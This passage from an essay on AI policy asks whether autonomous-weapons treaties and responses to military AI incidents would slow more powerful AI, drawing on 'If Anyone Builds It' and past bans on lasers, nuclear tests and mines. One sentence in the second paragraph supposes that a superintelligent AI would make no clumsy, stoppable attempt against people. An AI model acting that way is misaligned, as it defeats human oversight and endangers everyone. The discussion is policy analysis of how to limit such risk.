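Most of these responses would restrain only weapons. A company could suspend a drone, obey a stricter directive and sign up to rules for boats while still training a far more capable general-purpose model. Two of the responses could apply more broadly. A rule on nuclear launch would keep any AI, however advanced, out of one especially dangerous decision. An investigating body could also cover general-purpose models if governments gave it authority over AI companies, and armies' use of such models to suggest targets would be a good reason to grant that authority. Neither response would slow the development of more powerful AI. Slowing it would require limits on training or on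 the computing power used for training, which are not arms-control measures in the usual sense.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a disaster from weaker AI may well fail to produce such limits. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy attempt that they could stop and learn from. Any disaster people survived would therefore come from weaker AI, and they could respond to it without restricting superintelligence. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might ask for freedom to build a better AI for defence against pandemics. A drone manufacturer could also ask for freedom to build better AI after almost any of the six incidents.

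The earlier bans support this argument. The laser ban succeeded largely because it did not restrict lasers in general. The test ban removed the fallout but not the bombs, and Kimball and Boese found that public pressure for further arms control then faded because the most visible part of the arms race had gone. To win the Joint Chiefs' support, President John F. Kennedy had promised an aggressive programme of underground tests. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly prevent many deaths but also persuade people that governments had dealt with the danger from AI.

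However, the test ban was also a precedent for later treaties between the same rivals. A weapons treaty could give governments practice in inspecting software and agreeing on definitions, which any wider agreement on AI would require. Whether such a treaty would calm people or prepare them for further limits probably depends on what they wanted beforehand. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but expects this only if people were already worried about superintelligence and had allies in government ready to act. On that view, a military incident would add urgency to an existing demand, and people who want limits on advanced AI would have to draft them before the incident, as Austria drafted its mine treaty once Canada had set a deadline.
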